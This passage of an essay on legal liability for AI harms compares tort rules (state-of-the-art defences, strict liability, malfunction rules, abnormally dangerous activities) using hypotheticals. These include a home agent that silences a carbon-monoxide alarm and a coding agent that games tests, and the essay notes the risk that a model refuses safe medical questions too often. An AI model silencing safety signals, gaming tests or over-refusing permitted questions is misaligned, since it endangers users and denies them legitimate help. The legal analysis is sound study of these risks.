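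The Future of Life Institute's model bill gives the state of the art less weight. Under section 7(a), a court considers the state of the art "at the time of the conduct in question", but following it "shall not by itself preclude a finding of defectiveness" if the developer fell short on control, safety protocols or testing. A developer that did well on all three could still rely on the limits of current knowledge as a defence.

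The test for control would probably decide the carbon-monoxide case. The court must consider whether a person had "a genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand the model, and so could have prevented the harm. A control that nobody could realistically use does not rule out a defect. The resident might have had a stop button, but the agent had silenced the only signal that would have given anyone a reason to press it.

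The model bill's factors also include how a developer maintains its AI model, so a company that ignored a remedy discovered after launch would find it hard to rely on what was known at launch. The bill's weakness is that it lists more than a dozen factors without ranking them, so two juries could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same agent.

Another California bill, SB 813, would have favoured developers by creating a presumption against liability for any AI system certified by a state-approved private body. The claimant could rebut the presumption, perhaps by pointing to a missing safeguard such as a boiler cut-off. The bill was before the state Senate's appropriations committee in June 2025.

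### How much a warning should excuse

Both the AI LEAD Act and the model bill treat a poor warning as a ground for liability. The AI LEAD Act excuses developers from warning of open and obvious risks, but presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, would give a good warning much more legal effect. In July 2026 he described a problem with the 1998 restatement, which treats a malfunction as a departure from what the maker intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. But AI developers usually write safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from the maker's intention, and the maker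 is strictly liable even if the design was careful and the failure unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Suppose the home-agent company adds a rule against silencing a detector that is still measuring gas, and the rule cuts the number of exposed households from 300 a year to 30. If every failure of the rule counts as a malfunction, the company owes compensation to all 30, which comes to $3 million at $100,000 each. Without the rule, 300 households would have to prove a design defect. If only 5% of them succeeded, the company would pay $1.5 million, so it would save money by leaving the rule out.

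The example depends heavily on that 5%. Once anyone has shown that the rule works, each household can name it as the reasonable alternative design, and many more of them should win. The tax is therefore most harmful for safety measures unknown outside the company.

Geistfeld proposes returning to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A. A product would be defective if it malfunctioned in a way that frustrated consumers' expectations, and consumers who have been adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect zero risk. An accident alone would no longer prove a malfunction. Developers outside medicine would get protection close to that of comment k.

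The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as adequate. If a plain notice about gas alarms were enough, the company could rely on it and leave the agent in control of the detector. The rule would also do little for bystanders, who never see the notice.

### When no precaution exists

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is a leading advocate of strict liability for AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* starts from the rule that owners of dynamite and pet tigers must pay for the injuries these cause, even if the owners took reasonable precautions. He believes negligence law fails when a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent. In such a case, he wrote in a July 2026 manuscript, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". If he is right, the claim that nobody knows how to fix a model is a very good defence to negligence, which is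 why he wants strict liability instead.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, quotes that passage in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and disagrees. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case in which Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He also cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

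Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that told a jury it had been unable to reduce a serious danger "would invite a punitive damages award". He found no case of an AI developer trying this argument. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. For example, OpenAI's answer in *Raine* describes "state-of-the-art testing" of GPT-4o for effects on users' mental health. That claim concerns how well OpenAI looked for the risk, not whether anyone could have removed it.

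Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court can treat releasing a model as negligent, but negligence is hard to prove under *Lance*, because few AI models are too harmful for anyone to use. If a jury decides that a model's benefits outweigh its dangers, the release was reasonable and the injured person recovers nothing, so Weil's complaint is still valid for those cases.

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule to make negligence easier to prove. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The behaviour might be an act that would be a crime if a person did it, or one that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as silencing a gas alarm. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would have to prove this to win.

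The rule would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness. Finding one can be difficult because many independent model testers used to work for the large developers. The rule draws on an old doctrine about accidents that do not normally happen without negligence, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. The comparison is imperfect for reward hacking because, if the most careful developers also produce models that cheat, a single instance of cheating is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel.

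### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law already imposes strict liability for some risks that care cannot remove. Under the American Law Institute's current restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

This rule reverses the effect of the state-of-the-art defence. A claimant has to show that a serious risk remains despite reasonable care, so a developer's statement that nobody can make its model safe becomes part of the claimant's proof. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes this argument after the Hugging Face intrusion, reasoning that nobody can fully mitigate the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. Judges and juries would also no longer need to interpret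 current research to decide what counts as careful design. Renee Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* reaches a similar conclusion from developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

Applying the rule is harder. Weil thinks training the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, but he expects a dispute about whether the risk is significant enough. Ramakrishnan replies that highly capable models will soon be widespread. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things such as guns, as opposed to users. He also doubts that judges could draw a clear line around dangerous abilities. A model that can attack a power grid clearly counts as dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in ordinary code is much harder to classify.

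The home agent would probably fall outside the rule, since ordering groceries and adjusting the heating are not much like blasting. OpenAI's hacking tests fit better, because few companies run such tests and OpenAI ran these itself. But Porcaro concedes that the rule has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data, so Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to extend it.

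### The carbon-monoxide case under each rule

| Rule | Effect of proving that nobody can cure the tendency | Likely result for the resident |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Same as under existing California law, but the company cannot blame the agent | Good prospects under the consumer-expectations test |
| AI LEAD Act | Defeats a design claim if no safer design was feasible at sale | Probably wins by naming the boiler cut-off |
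| SB 813 | Matters less than certification, which creates a presumption for the company | Must rebut the presumption if the agent was certified |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Relevant, but not enough if control or testing was poor | Probably wins, because nobody had a realistic chance to intervene |
| Geistfeld's expectations test | Matters less than the warning | Wins if the company published only the 3% average, but could lose after a clear warning about gas alarms |
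| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Evidence of care, which the jury may reject | Reaches a jury and probably wins, because the company gave the agent control of the detector |
| General strict liability | None | Wins by proving that the agent caused the poisoning |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Supports the claim | Probably loses, because a home agent is not dangerous enough |

The resident has a good chance of winning under most of these rules because the company failed to take an easy precaution. The choice of rule matters more when no such precaution exists.

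### Use and research: a numerical comparison

Suppose an agent that writes software occasionally games a test, and a faulty program later injures someone as a result. The company cannot tell in advance which programs are dangerous, and it has already taken every useful precaution. Each task carries a 1-in-250,000 chance of an injury costing $1 million, or $4 a task on average. The company can sell the agent for five kinds of work, with a million tasks of each kind a year. After all costs except injuries, it would earn $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1 a task on the five kinds.

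Under negligence, a jury that considers the product as a whole weighs earnings of $25 million against injuries of $20 million and finds the release reasonable. The company pays no compensation, so it sells the agent for all five kinds of work. Under strict liability, it must pay an average of $4 a task, so it drops the two kinds of work that earn less than that.

| Yearly result | Negligence | Strict liability |
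|---|---|---|
| Kinds of work sold | 5 | 3 |
| Earnings before compensation | $25 million | $21 million |
| People injured | 20 | 12 |
| Cost of injuries | $20 million | $12 million |
| Who bears that cost | The injured people | The company |
| Earnings minus injuries | $5 million | $9 million |

A jury could reach the same level of use under negligence if it considered each kind of work separately and found the last two negligent. Courts seldom do this for ordinary activities. If a truck driver takes a longer road because it is prettier, the extra driving puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call it negligent. Ramakrishnan believes courts would be less lenient with AI, because no social custom permits the release of a dangerous model. Even then, the 12 people injured in the three worthwhile kinds of work would get no compensation.

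He objects to strict liability mainly because the developer does not collect all the benefits of its model's work. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse such questions far too often. Suppose each task in the example also brings $2 of benefit to people who pay nothing for it. The fourth kind of work is now worth $5 a task against $4 of harm and should go ahead, while the fifth is worth only $3 and should not. Strict liability stops the fourth, and negligence allows the fifth. Each error costs society $1 million a year, so the two rules do equally well. Negligence does better than strict liability if the outside benefits are larger, and worse if they are smaller.

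Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise AI that brings such benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the model handles any particular question, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still save money when the model refused to answer. A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would solve this, but he doubts any government could administer that.

The rules differ even more in their effect on research. Suppose a $2 million project has an even chance of finding a method that halves the risk and adds 50 cents to the cost of each task. Under strict liability, success would cut the company's total cost per task from $4 to $2.50. The company could then sell four kinds of work, and its yearly profit would rise from $9 million to $14 million. An even chance of an extra $5 million a year is worth $2.5 million a year, so the project should pay for itself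 within a year.

Under negligence, the company would lose money by finding a way to prevent the injuries. It would then have to adopt the method, because it would be careless not to spend 50 cents to prevent $2 of injuries. Its earnings would fall from $25 million to $22.5 million, and it would also have paid for the research. A company that cared only about profit would leave the problem unsolved, although a solution would save society $10 million a year in injuries. A defence based on inability to remove a risk has the same flaw, because it ends once someone finds a remedy.

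Anthropic and OpenAI have published ways to reduce reward hacking without pressure from a general strict liability rule, perhaps because customers and staff want reliable models. The Fifth Circuit's expert-manufacturer standard also suggests that a court could treat a failure to do research as negligent.

Strict liability has its full effect only if injured people claim. If half of them never discover that an AI wrote the faulty program, the company pays an average of $2 a task. It then sells the fourth kind of work as well, and 16 people are hurt each year instead of 12.

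### Harm too large to pay for

The comparison also assumes that the developer can pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and so save it from bankruptcy.

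A law could also cap what the developer owes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957 at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The cap lets victims receive some money quickly, but someone other than the industry bears any loss above it. The paper suggests that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to accept certification and document their safety work thoroughly. A cap makes less sense for insurable injuries like the carbon-monoxide poisoning.

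### The incentive not to look

A company that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger. The resident's lawyers will use the home-agent company's 3% figure to argue for punitive damages, while a rival that never ran the test has no such document. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

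Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI, because so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies that create them. Regulators can require drug and chemical makers to run tests, while American AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to investigate.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. A claimant could get ordinary compensation without proving what the company knew, but that knowledge could still increase the award. Evidence about causation would become more dangerous to the company, because causation would be most of what the claimant had to prove. This could affect a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in an attack, whereas victims may never learn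 which model the criminal used if the weights are public. Under strict liability, the developer might publish for that reason alone. Under negligence, it would have to consider that a jury might find publication careless.

Some of the proposals try to discourage developers from remaining ignorant of risks. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could presume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. This presumption would not cover tests that were never run, but the bill also lets a court treat inadequate testing as evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that injure someone after failing to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally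 liable if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used.

Ramakrishnan doubts that even these measures would be enough, because any threat of damages gives a company some reason not to look for risks. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and to give independent inspectors the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they have done so.
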